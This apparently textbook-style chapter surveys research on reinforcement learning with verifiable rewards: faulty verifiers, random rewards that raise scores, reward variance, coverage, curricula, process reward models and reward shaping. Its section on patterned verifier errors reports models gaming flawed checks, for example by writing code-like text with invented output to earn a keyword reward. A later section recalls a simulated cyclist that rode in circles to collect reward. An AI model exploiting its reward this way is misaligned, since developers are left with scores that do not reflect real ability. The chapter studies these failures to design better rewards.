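Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the average effect when errors strike at random. They define

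J = (share of correct rollouts accepted) − (share of wrong rollouts accepted)

J is the rate at which a verifier accepts correct rollouts minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, so a perfect verifier has J = 1 and a coin flip has J = 0. The average advantage of correct rollouts exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a quarter of rollouts are correct and the verifier accepts 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Then J is 0.7, the verifier accepts 27.5% of all rollouts, σ is about 0.45, and the difference in average advantage is about 1.57. With a perfect verifier, the difference would be about 2.31.

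### How much error training tolerates

In this theory, only the sign of J determines where training ends up. If J is positive, the policy eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier but takes longer. If J is negative, the policy gets steadily worse. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J.

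Real runs stop after a limited time, however, so a delay can lower the final score. In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the same experiments, models trained at J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although J was still 0.4, so the theory leaves out something about the model.

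Real verifiers often make errors that follow a pattern, which a policy can learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding specific errors to a perfect verifier. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

False negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

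False positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, nearly every rollout was earning the reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. In another test, the verifier accepted any response containing a particular word. The final score was 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect verifier.

The difference came from what the models wrote alongside each word. A correct solution can open with "Certainly", so the models kept doing the arithmetic. But they got "python" into a response by writing code-like text followed by an invented output, and training reinforced that instead of calculation. Egashira and colleagues measured this by averaging the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given to responses containing a phrase. Common phrases with a negative average led to collapse, while common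 ones with a positive average usually led to a plateau.

The verifier's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer would accept half as many wrong answers as one that accepted them on both sides, yet it gave worse results. Using a perfect verifier every tenth step largely eliminated the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using one every second step.

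### Random rewards that raise scores

A coin flip accepts correct and wrong rollouts equally often, so it should teach a model nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, nevertheless raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by more than 20 points with random rewards:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
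| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random and wrong-answer rewards, or got worse.

The Qwen model's existing tendency to reason in Python code explains part of the gain. Before training, it used code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After training with any of the spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more. Prompting the model to use code also raised its score. But if each kind of answer had kept its original accuracy, switching entirely to code would have raised the score from 49.4% to only 60.9%. On that assumption, the increased use of code accounts for at most about half of the gain from coin-flip rewards.

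Researchers disagree about the rest. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to GRPO's clipping, which can amplify behaviour the model already favours even when the rewards carry no information. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

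Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations with better controls in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used copies of OLMo-2 7B that its developers had saved at different points during training, and they generated new arithmetic problems so the model could not have memorised the answers. One copy, saved soon after the developers switched to a more selective mix of data, started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average from coin-flip rewards. Memorised answers therefore can't explain every such gain.

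They also tested a proposal from *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) that more accurate models benefit because they write fewer wrong rollouts that could be rewarded by chance. They trained an earlier and a later copy of OLMo-2 on the same two sets of stored rollouts, with rewards assigned by the same coin flips. The later copy gained 13.7 points on one set and 4.5 on the other, while the earlier copy gained 2.9 and 0.6. Since the rollouts and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models themselves.

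In a third test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23%. They infer that the prompt brings out abilities the model already has, and that some of the random updates happen to strengthen them.

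A correct criterion is still necessary. The average gain of 26.8 points came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve copies from that phase of training, the average effect of coin flips ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points. For a copy from just before that phase, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, compared with 4.3 for coin flips. A developer would also need correct answers to find out which runs had improved.

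The results weaken many published claims about new rewards. If rewarding answers by coin flip can raise a model's score by 21 points, a similar rise under a new reward is poor evidence that the reward taught the model anything. Testing on recent problems helps. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the training data for all the tested models, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for rewarding correct answers, while the other rewards changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Testing on several model families also matters, since of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

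### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, proposed a general rule about checking in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). It holds that tasks become easier to train AI on in direct proportion to their verifiability, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability here has five parts:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
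2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

The first four describe a good criterion of success, and the fifth is the graded signal of progress. Preparation can improve some of them. For example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, unless someone has already written down the answer.

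Wei's claim fails as a strict law. He gives no scale for measuring verifiability, so the proportion has no definite meaning, and training can vary enormously in difficulty while the check stays the same. Two copies of OLMo-2 both started at 3.5% on Mao and colleagues' arithmetic problems and trained with the same correct rewards, but their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Barzilai and colleagues' parity puzzle is trivial to check, but the time needed to learn it grows exponentially with its length. The prediction that AI will solve every solvable, easily verified task is hard to refute, because anyone can say that an unsolved task was not solvable.

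Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to check, and a fair test of his claim would need to compare progress on such tasks with progress on tasks that are easy to check.

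The rule is still a plausible tendency, because fast and reliable checks allow a model to make many informative updates, as AlphaProof did. The experiments with faulty verifiers suggest, though, that the pattern of the errors can matter more than their number.

The fifth property, a continuous reward, is the one most often missing. Wei acknowledges that most benchmarks mark a solution as right or wrong, and he suggests averaging those marks over many examples to get a continuous reward. This average can show that one model is better than another, but it can't rank eight failed attempts at the same problem, because each scores 0.

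## Why pass-or-fail rewards stall on the hardest problems

In GRPO, when every rollout in a group fails, each gets an advantage of zero, so the group doesn't change the policy except through any KL penalty. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spectral Policy Optimization* that such groups are common early in training, when the model still reasons poorly. Small groups and tight length limits, which trainers use to save computation, make them even more common.

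### How often a whole group fails

As in the calculation of pass@k, a whole group of G rollouts fails with probability (1 − p)^G. For groups of 16, as in R1-Zero's training:

| Pass rate | Groups in which all 16 fail | Average number of groups until one contains a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 85% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 63 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 625 |

At a pass rate of 1%, most of the computation goes to groups that contribute nothing, but training can still make progress. With 16 rollouts per group, about one group in seven contains a success, and GRPO gives a lone success an advantage of +3.87. At a pass rate of 0.01%, the policy produces only about one success in every 10,000 rollouts.

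Groups in which every rollout succeeds have zero advantages too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) excludes both all-correct and all-wrong groups from its analysis for this reason. The all-correct groups matter less, since the policy has little left to learn from those problems.

A problem whose solution has many steps can easily have a very low pass rate. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, the policy gets each one right with probability 0.3, and any mistake ruins the answer. A rollout then succeeds with probability 0.3^10, or about once in 170,000 attempts. If DeepSeek had used all of R1-Zero's roughly 5.3 million rollouts on this one problem and the pass rate had stayed the same, about 31 would have succeeded.

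Now suppose a checker examines each step as the policy writes it, and the policy can retry a wrong step before going on. Each step takes an average of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, attempts, so all ten take about 33. The policy needs far fewer attempts, even though it is no better at any step than before, because it keeps the steps it has already got right.

A wrong step does less harm in a real chain of thought than in this calculation, because the model can notice the mistake and go back. The policy's improvements also multiply across steps. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the whole solution becomes about 18 times as likely.

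### Reward variance

The same difficulty arises with rewards that take any value, including the scores of a reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse it through the reward variance, which measures how far apart the rewards are for responses that the current policy is likely to write. For one problem x, it is the average of

(r(x, y) − mean reward on x)²

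over rollouts y from the policy. They prove that the time the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

(average reward variance over the training problems)^(−1/3)

where the variance is that of the starting policy. The bound holds whether the rise is in the reward used for training or in the true reward that it stands for. When the variance is low, the gradient is small. The proof also shows that the gradient can't grow quickly as training proceeds, so the policy can't soon escape the flat region.

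The theorem applies to any policy that uses a softmax, the standard function for turning a network's outputs into next-token probabilities. It assumes that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The bound's constant factor depends on the size of the rise, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters.

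A pass-or-fail reward has variance p(1 − p) on a problem with pass rate p. This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, about 0.01 at 1% and about 0.001 at 0.1%, and it approaches zero as the pass rate does. Because of the cube root in the bound, the minimum time would be only about six times longer if all the training problems had a pass rate of 0.1% instead of 50%. But this minimum assumes exact gradients. A real trainer estimates the gradient from samples, and the estimate is zero when no sample succeeds, so the actual delay can be much longer.

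Variance is also separate from accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, which is the share of response pairs it ranks in the right order. A model that scores three responses 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 may rank them perfectly, but its scores barely vary. Razin and colleagues analyze a tabular policy, a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response. They prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes improvement arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it much faster. The inaccurate model works because it scores one good response far above all the others, even though it ranks most of those others wrongly.

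They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several reward models. A strong existing reward model stood in for people's true preferences. To make a perfectly accurate reward model that scored responses too similarly to be informative, they compressed that model's scores without changing their order, which gave a reward variance of 0.111. The reward models they trained in the usual way ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly, but had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. The policy's true reward rose more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones.

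After one pass through the data, the rise in true reward correlated with reward variance (0.83) and with accuracy on the policy's own responses (−0.28). The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately squeezed model, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy also matters more in long runs, where training against an inaccurate reward model can eventually lower the true reward.

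An extreme case is a problem that the policy never solves, where the verifier makes no mistakes but gives every rollout the same score. The variance in scores also depends on the policy, so the same verifier can help train a model that solves the problem one time in five but be useless for one that never does.

### Coverage

The theory of coverage estimates how many samples training needs. Coverage is roughly the probability the base model gives to good responses. On a single problem with a pass-or-fail reward, coverage is the pass rate. *TailSFT* (2026) measures coverage over a set of problems by pass@k at large k. It notes that the initial pass rate on a problem determines the learning signal available before the model has learned anything useful from easier problems.

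This measure can overstate a model's ability. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that many samples can produce a correct answer by chance when there are few possible answers. For example, twenty random guesses at a question with five choices include the right one 99% of the time.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out the cost in a simplified language model. Only its last layer learns, and each prompt has a single correct response. If the base model writes that response with probability α, a form of policy gradient can raise the probability to 1 − ε with a number of graded attempts of about

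(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here γ measures how clearly the correct next token stands out from the alternatives. When α is tiny, the 1/α term dominates, so a response that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many attempts. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar result, with sample bounds that grow in proportion to a coefficient for the base model's coverage, again up to logarithmic factors.

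If the base model does no better than random guessing on a response of N tokens, with k choices for each, α is 1/k^N and the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with length. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm using only outcome rewards can do substantially better. A reward after each token that shows whether the response is correct so far reduces the k^N attempts to N × k. With ten choices and twenty tokens, that is 200 instead of 10^20. The base model then only has to give each correct next token a reasonable probability, as in the example with ten steps.

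Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the effect of coverage directly. They trained models to produce a particular film quotation, with a reward only when the response contained it exactly:

| Model | Chance of the quotation before training | After pass-or-fail training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
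| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Even Qwen2-7B showed no progress for about 40 steps before it improved rapidly. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, never wrote the quotation and so never earned a reward. After the researchers fine-tuned it to write the quotation 42.8% of the time, the same reinforcement learning raised that rate to 100%. Its initial failure was therefore due to low coverage, not an inability to learn the quotation.

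A graded reward partly made up for poor coverage. Clay and colleagues scored responses by how many edits would turn them into the quotation, and Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which was to count the pairs of integers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Before training, the model solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Pass-or-fail rewards raised this to 10.2%, and partial credit for reaching five parts of the known solution raised it to 92.2%.

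The starting pass rate doesn't fully determine how much pass-or-fail training helps, though. The quotation and the AIME problem began at nearly the same rate, but the training almost perfected one and barely improved the other. Partial credit has limits as well. The researchers trained another copy of the model to avoid the correct AIME solution. Training with partial credit then raised its average reward to about 0.6, so it relearned some of the intermediate steps, but it never reached the right answer. Both graded rewards also required someone to know the solution already.

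### The star-graph experiment

Few experiments deliberately start from a pass rate of zero, but *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) does, using a simple puzzle. A star graph has a centre with several branches leading out of it. The prompt lists the graph's connections and gives the centre as the start and the end of one branch as the destination. The model has to write the path between them. In a small example, the start is node 4, the destination is node 7 and the answer is 4, 2, 7.

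All branches start at the centre, so the model has to find out which one leads to the destination. It can do this in its chain of thought by following one branch to the end, going back and trying the next. The puzzle needs no outside knowledge, and its difficulty is easy to adjust. The hard version had ten branches and paths of ten nodes. Prakash and Buvanesh trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with five rollouts per question and rewarded only the complete correct path. They deliberately didn't fine-tune it on worked solutions first.

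They tried four methods:

- Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.
- VinePPO scores each step by how much it changes the policy's chance of success, which it estimates by running new rollouts from before and after the step.
- Progress rewards make the same comparison with rollouts from a different policy, called the prover, and add the result to the outcome reward.
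- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the policy for getting at least one success in N attempts, to encourage varied attempts.

All four methods stayed at a success rate of zero. The methods that score steps take about five times as long per round, so Prakash and Buvanesh trained them for about five times as long, but the success rate was still zero. The implementations seem to have been sound, because the model learned an easier version of the task with all four methods. That version had three branches and paths of three nodes, and the model succeeded at it about 20% of the time before training.

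VinePPO and progress rewards failed even though they were meant to be dense, giving useful feedback throughout a solution. Both calculate a step's value by subtracting the success rate of rollouts started before the step from the rate of those started after it. If no rollout succeeds from either point, the step's value is 0, even if the step was good. The dense reward is therefore zero on the same problems where the outcome reward is zero. Running more rollouts from each point didn't help.

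Progress rewards offer a possible way around this because the prover can be a better model than the policy being trained. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These gave non-zero scores to about 50% and 60% of steps, but the policy still failed, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect the provers were too different from the policy. A step that helps a stronger model can be useless to a policy that can't continue from it. Giving attempts different scores is therefore not enough if those scores don't lead the policy towards steps it can use.

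Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning gives failures very large weights when failure is nearly certain, and these weights also drove the model to repeat characters. A stronger KL penalty early in training kept the model stable, but its success rate was zero even on graphs with five branches and paths of five nodes, which the model could learn with ordinary Dr. GRPO.

Changing the training problems worked where changing the algorithm had not. Prakash and Buvanesh kept Dr. GRPO as it was and added easier graphs in equal proportion to the hard ones:

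| Graphs added to the hard ones | Learned the hard graphs? | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches, 5-node paths | Yes | Learned a search that carried over |
| 2 branches, 5-node paths | No | Often tried two branches, then committed to an answer |
| 5 branches, 2-node paths | No | Looked up the answer in the list of connections |
| All three kinds | Yes | Learned every kind in the mixture |

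With either of the two unhelpful additions, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. Both additions taught the model a shortcut, since it could solve graphs with two branches by trying both and graphs with two-node paths without searching. The graphs with five branches and five-node paths required the same search as the hard ones, but their paths were short enough for the model to succeed sometimes. The prover that solved about 65% of the hard graphs had trained only on these easier graphs.

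It is hard to know in advance which easy problems will teach a transferable method, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty. This worked in their experiment even though the mixture contained both unhelpful kinds of problem. Their evidence comes from one small model and one puzzle, and the remedy requires problems the model can already solve occasionally. Mathematics and programming may not offer such a neat series of easier versions.

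### Why pass-or-fail training often works

Pass-or-fail rewards do work on many hard problems. R1-Zero improved greatly on the AIME with no credit for partial solutions. This works because, as Wei noted, the average of many pass-or-fail marks can fall anywhere between pass and fail. A policy that solves a problem 3% of the time gets a higher average reward than one that solves it 2% of the time, so over enough rollouts, training can favor habits that make success more likely. R1-Zero also started at a useful level, scoring 15.6% on the AIME. If every problem had that pass rate, only about 7% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no correct answer.

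Averaging pass-or-fail rewards over problems of different difficulty can also provide a graded signal. Suppose the policy gets each step right with probability 0.3, as before. It solves a two-step problem 9% of the time, so 78% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. If training on short problems raises the per-step probability to 0.8, and longer problems use the same skills, the pass rate on a ten-step problem rises from about one in 170,000 to 11%. Pass-or-fail rewards can then improve the policy on that problem too.

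Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, prove a version of this for a small transformer that already knows every individual step and must learn to carry them out in the right order. When all the problems exceed a critical length, the initial gradient shrinks exponentially with length. Training on a mixture of lengths gets around this, even if nobody orders the problems from easy to hard. If each length is only a few times the one before, progress on the shorter problems starts to help with the longer ones before the policy has fully mastered the shorter ones. If the gaps are large, the reward on the longer problems stays near zero for a long time and then rises suddenly. Experiments on multiplying numbers of various digit lengths showed both patterns, although with large gaps the reward sometimes never rose.

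Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) obtain a similar result in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* for the task of following a chain of connections to its end. A simplified transformer learns the task in time polynomial in the chain's length if enough training problems start near the end. If every problem starts far from the end, the policy barely changes for an exponentially long time.

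They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on the hardest level, 15. The model solved 52.9% of the test problems after training on level 15 alone, and 96.2% after training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15. A mixture of levels 1 to 10 raised the score to 91.6% from the level-15-only result, even though it included no problems as hard as the test. Training only on very simple problems didn't work. Training only on the hardest problems was a much milder failure here than on the star graphs.

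Training on easy problems may also hurt performance on hard ones. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is Not Always Correct*, model hard problems as those that only rare chains of thought can solve. They prove that, in their model, training without a KL penalty makes common chains so dominant that the rare ones almost disappear, and that leaving out easy problems helps to preserve them. This result is in tension with the remedy for star graphs. Both could be right if easy problems help when they teach steps that hard problems need, but hurt when they reward a common method that fails on hard problems. The model that learned to try only two branches is an example of the second case.

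A shortage of correct attempts doesn't explain every case in which training stalls. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies problems on which the reward barely improved even with many more correct attempts in each update. The model learned smaller parts of these problems, but this didn't help it solve the full versions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B on a larger model's correct solutions also failed on these problems, though it improved results on others.

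## Rewarding progress within a solution

Clay and colleagues could give partial credit on their AIME problem because they knew its solution. Developers build process reward models, which score each step of a solution, to give similar credit on problems that nobody has broken into parts. They usually train these models on solutions with a label on every step, fitting them to predict the labels. What the scores mean therefore depends on what the labels mean, and researchers have used two quite different kinds of label.

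### Correct steps and useful steps

A label can record whether a step is correct, or whether it makes a right final answer more likely. The second can be written as a change in value. Let V be the probability that the policy reaches the right answer from a given point in its solution. Then

progress of a step = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

Suppose a rectangle has a perimeter of 20 and an area of 24, and the task is to find its diagonal d. The policy writes four steps. A trainer runs ten continuations from each point before the final answer and counts how many succeed:

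| Step | Correct? | V before | V after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sides satisfy a + b = 10 and ab = 24 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Opposite sides of a rectangle are equal | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| d² = a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab | Yes | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| d² = 100 − 48 = 52, so d = √52 | Yes | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 |

A person grading the steps for correctness would accept all four. The second step is true but gets the policy no closer to the diagonal, so its progress is zero.

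A false step can also make progress. The policy might guess that both sides are 5, which gives an area of 25. That is slightly more than the required 24, so it next tries 6 and 4, which are correct. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that wrong steps can help by ruling out possibilities. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that step rewards should measure progress because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer.

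They also warn against scoring a step by V(after) alone, as several earlier methods did, because V(after) also depends on how promising the solution was before the step. In their example, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. Ranking by V(after) keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one.

Progress depends on the policy as well as the step. A policy that always solved the rectangle problem would have V = 1 at every point, so none of these steps would show any progress. The same is true of a policy that never solved it, with V = 0 throughout.

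### Labels from people

Early work used human labels for correctness. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K to compare feedback on steps with feedback on outcomes. Outcome feedback produced about as many correct final answers as step feedback and needed less labelling. But correct reasoning required step feedback or a reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with correct final answers, their best system reduced the share with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

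OpenAI took this much further in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), which came with about 800,000 human step labels. The labellers read a model's solutions to competition problems and marked each step up to the first incorrect one. Stopping there avoids having to decide whether a step that builds on a mistake is correct, which is often unclear.

The resulting process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities gave a score for the whole solution. Multiplying favours short solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a five-step solution scores 0.77 and a twenty-step solution scores 0.36. The model picked a correct solution from many samples for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on outcomes. Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose between finished solutions, not to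 train the policy, which turned out to be harder.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are too expensive to keep collecting as the policy changes. Math-Shepherd (2024) generates labels by sampling instead. A model continues the solution several times from the end of each step, and the step is labelled good if at least one continuation reaches the known answer. A process reward model is then trained to predict these labels. VinePPO, one of the methods that failed on the star graphs, uses such samples directly, without a reward model.

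Both need many extra rollouts. Cui and colleagues estimate that they need about ten times as many for each step as ordinary outcome training. Small samples are also unreliable. With ten continuations from each point, the first step of the rectangle solution showed progress of +0.2, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.21, so the true progress could easily be zero. A hundred continuations from each point would reduce the error to about 0.07.

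Sampling also measures how often the model succeeds after a step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. If a step contains a mistake that the model usually notices and repairs, most continuations succeed and the step gets a good label. This makes the scores worse at locating mistakes, but it may not matter to a trainer who wants to reward progress.

### Measuring progress with a different policy

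Setlur and colleagues show that adding progress scores to the outcome reward gains nothing on average when progress is measured with the policy in training. The policy gradient already favours steps that raise this policy's chance of success, so the scores only repeat that preference. On hard problems, the scores are also close to zero at nearly every step.

Their solution is to use a separate prover, as in the progress rewards tried on the star graphs. The credit for a step becomes

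V_policy(after the step) + c × (V_prover(after the step) − V_prover(before the step))

where c sets the weight of the prover's opinion. In practice, they train a model to predict the prover's progress, so they don't have to sample continuations for every new solution.

The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak one fails from everywhere. A very strong one succeeds from everywhere, including after a step that merely restates the question. One way to build a prover of intermediate strength is to let the policy make K attempts and keep the best. If a verifier picks the best attempt, the prover's chance of success is pass@K. Suppose a step raises the policy's own chance from 5% to 10%:

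| Attempts allowed | Success before | Success after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | +5 points |
| 4 | 19% | 34% | +16 points |
| 64 | 96% | 99.9% | +4 points |

Four attempts make the step's measured benefit about three times as large, but with 64 it is hard to detect again. This fits experiments by Setlur and colleagues, in which values of K above 1 but not too large worked best. A prover can even be weaker than the policy, as long as it succeeds more often from the policy's good steps than from its bad ones.

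They tested the method on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with the prover's scores was five to six times as sample-efficient as training with outcome rewards alone, and final accuracy was more than 6% higher. Earlier attempts to use automatically labelled step scores in reinforcement learning had gained only 1% to 2%. The larger gain is good evidence that what the scores measure matters, though the prover also has to suit the policy. On the star graphs, provers that gave many steps non-zero scores still didn't help.

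### Learning step scores from outcomes alone

Another approach needs neither step labels nor extra continuations. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) starts with two copies of a language model, leaves one fixed as a reference and trains the other as the scorer. The score of each token is

β · log( π_scorer(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_reference(y_t | x, y_<t) )

where β is a constant. A token scores above zero if the scorer gives it a higher probability than the reference does. The scores add up over the rollout, and training adjusts the scorer so that a high total predicts a correct final answer. Only the total is ever compared with a label, but because it is a sum, each token ends up with a score of its own. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data brought no further improvement.

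Cui and colleagues' method, PRIME, uses these scores in reinforcement learning. After each batch of rollouts, a verifier checks the answers, the scorer learns from the results, and the policy learns from both the results and the token scores. Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with RLOO, a method much like GRPO, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so it needed about half the time. Its final training reward was 6.9% higher.

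The scorer needed continual updating. A scorer trained in advance and then frozen started out accurate but got worse as the policy's writing drifted away from its training data. Scorers that kept learning from the policy's new rollouts became more accurate. The best starting point for the scorer was a copy of the policy, which worked better than starting from a scorer trained on 500,000 additional examples.

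These experiments used a model from the Qwen2.5-Math family, whose scores rise even with random rewards. The RLOO runs started from the same model, so this can't easily explain PRIME's advantage over them, but the result would be more convincing if it were repeated with other model families.

A plain sum is a strange way to combine steps, since one serious mistake can ruin a solution however good the rest is. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, build that idea into the scorer. For each step, it estimates the probability p_t that the solution contains an error by that point. Training combines the estimates into a single prediction about the final answer:

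prediction = sum of w_t · p_t, where w_t is proportional to e^(p_t/τ)

Steps that look wrong get more weight, and a smaller τ increases the difference. For estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 with τ = 1, the prediction is 0.52, compared with a plain average of 0.37. Using only the highest estimate failed in practice, although it would match the idea of a weakest link more exactly, because the scorer learned to judge the complete solution and gave meaningless values to everything before it.

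Jia and colleagues trained several kinds of scorer on the same collection of solutions, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They then tested how well each one located the first error in a solution (an F1 score, which combines accuracy on correct and faulty solutions) and how often it chose a correct answer from 8 to 64 attempts:

| Source of the step scores | Finding the first error (F1) | Choosing a correct answer (%) |
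|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| Sum of log ratios | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| Weakest link | 40.2 | 55.2 |

Choosing the most common answer, without a scorer, was right 50.2% of the time. The Math-Shepherd scorer was much worse than the weakest-link scorer at finding errors but nearly as good at choosing answers, roughly as expected if its scores reflect the chance of success more than the correctness of each step. The log-ratio scorer showed the opposite pattern, so a test of one ability is a poor guide to the other.

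The weakest-link method assumes that a right answer means every step was right, and the penguin problem shows how this can fail. The method also does worse than scorers trained on human step labels, and Jia and colleagues have not yet tested it in reinforcement learning.

### Which added rewards are safe

Adding step rewards can change which behaviour earns the most total reward. In a well-known case that predates language models, a simulated cyclist received a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

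Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid this. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each situation. For a chain of thought, the situation is the problem and the text so far. The added reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less. Training on chains of thought usually has no discount, so γ = 1. A reward of this form never changes which policies are best. They also proved a converse: an added reward of any other form can make a worse policy look best, unless one knows more about the task.

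The proof is easy to see when γ = 1. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

total added reward = Φ(end) − Φ(start)

If Φ is 0 at every ending, the total is −Φ(start), which is the same for every rollout on a problem. The cyclist could no longer gain by circling, because riding away from the goal would cancel the reward for riding toward it.

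The exact progress scores from the rectangle problem also pass this test. They add up to 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7, which is the outcome reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.3. For a wrong answer, the total would have been 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. The total therefore ranks solutions the same way the verifier does.

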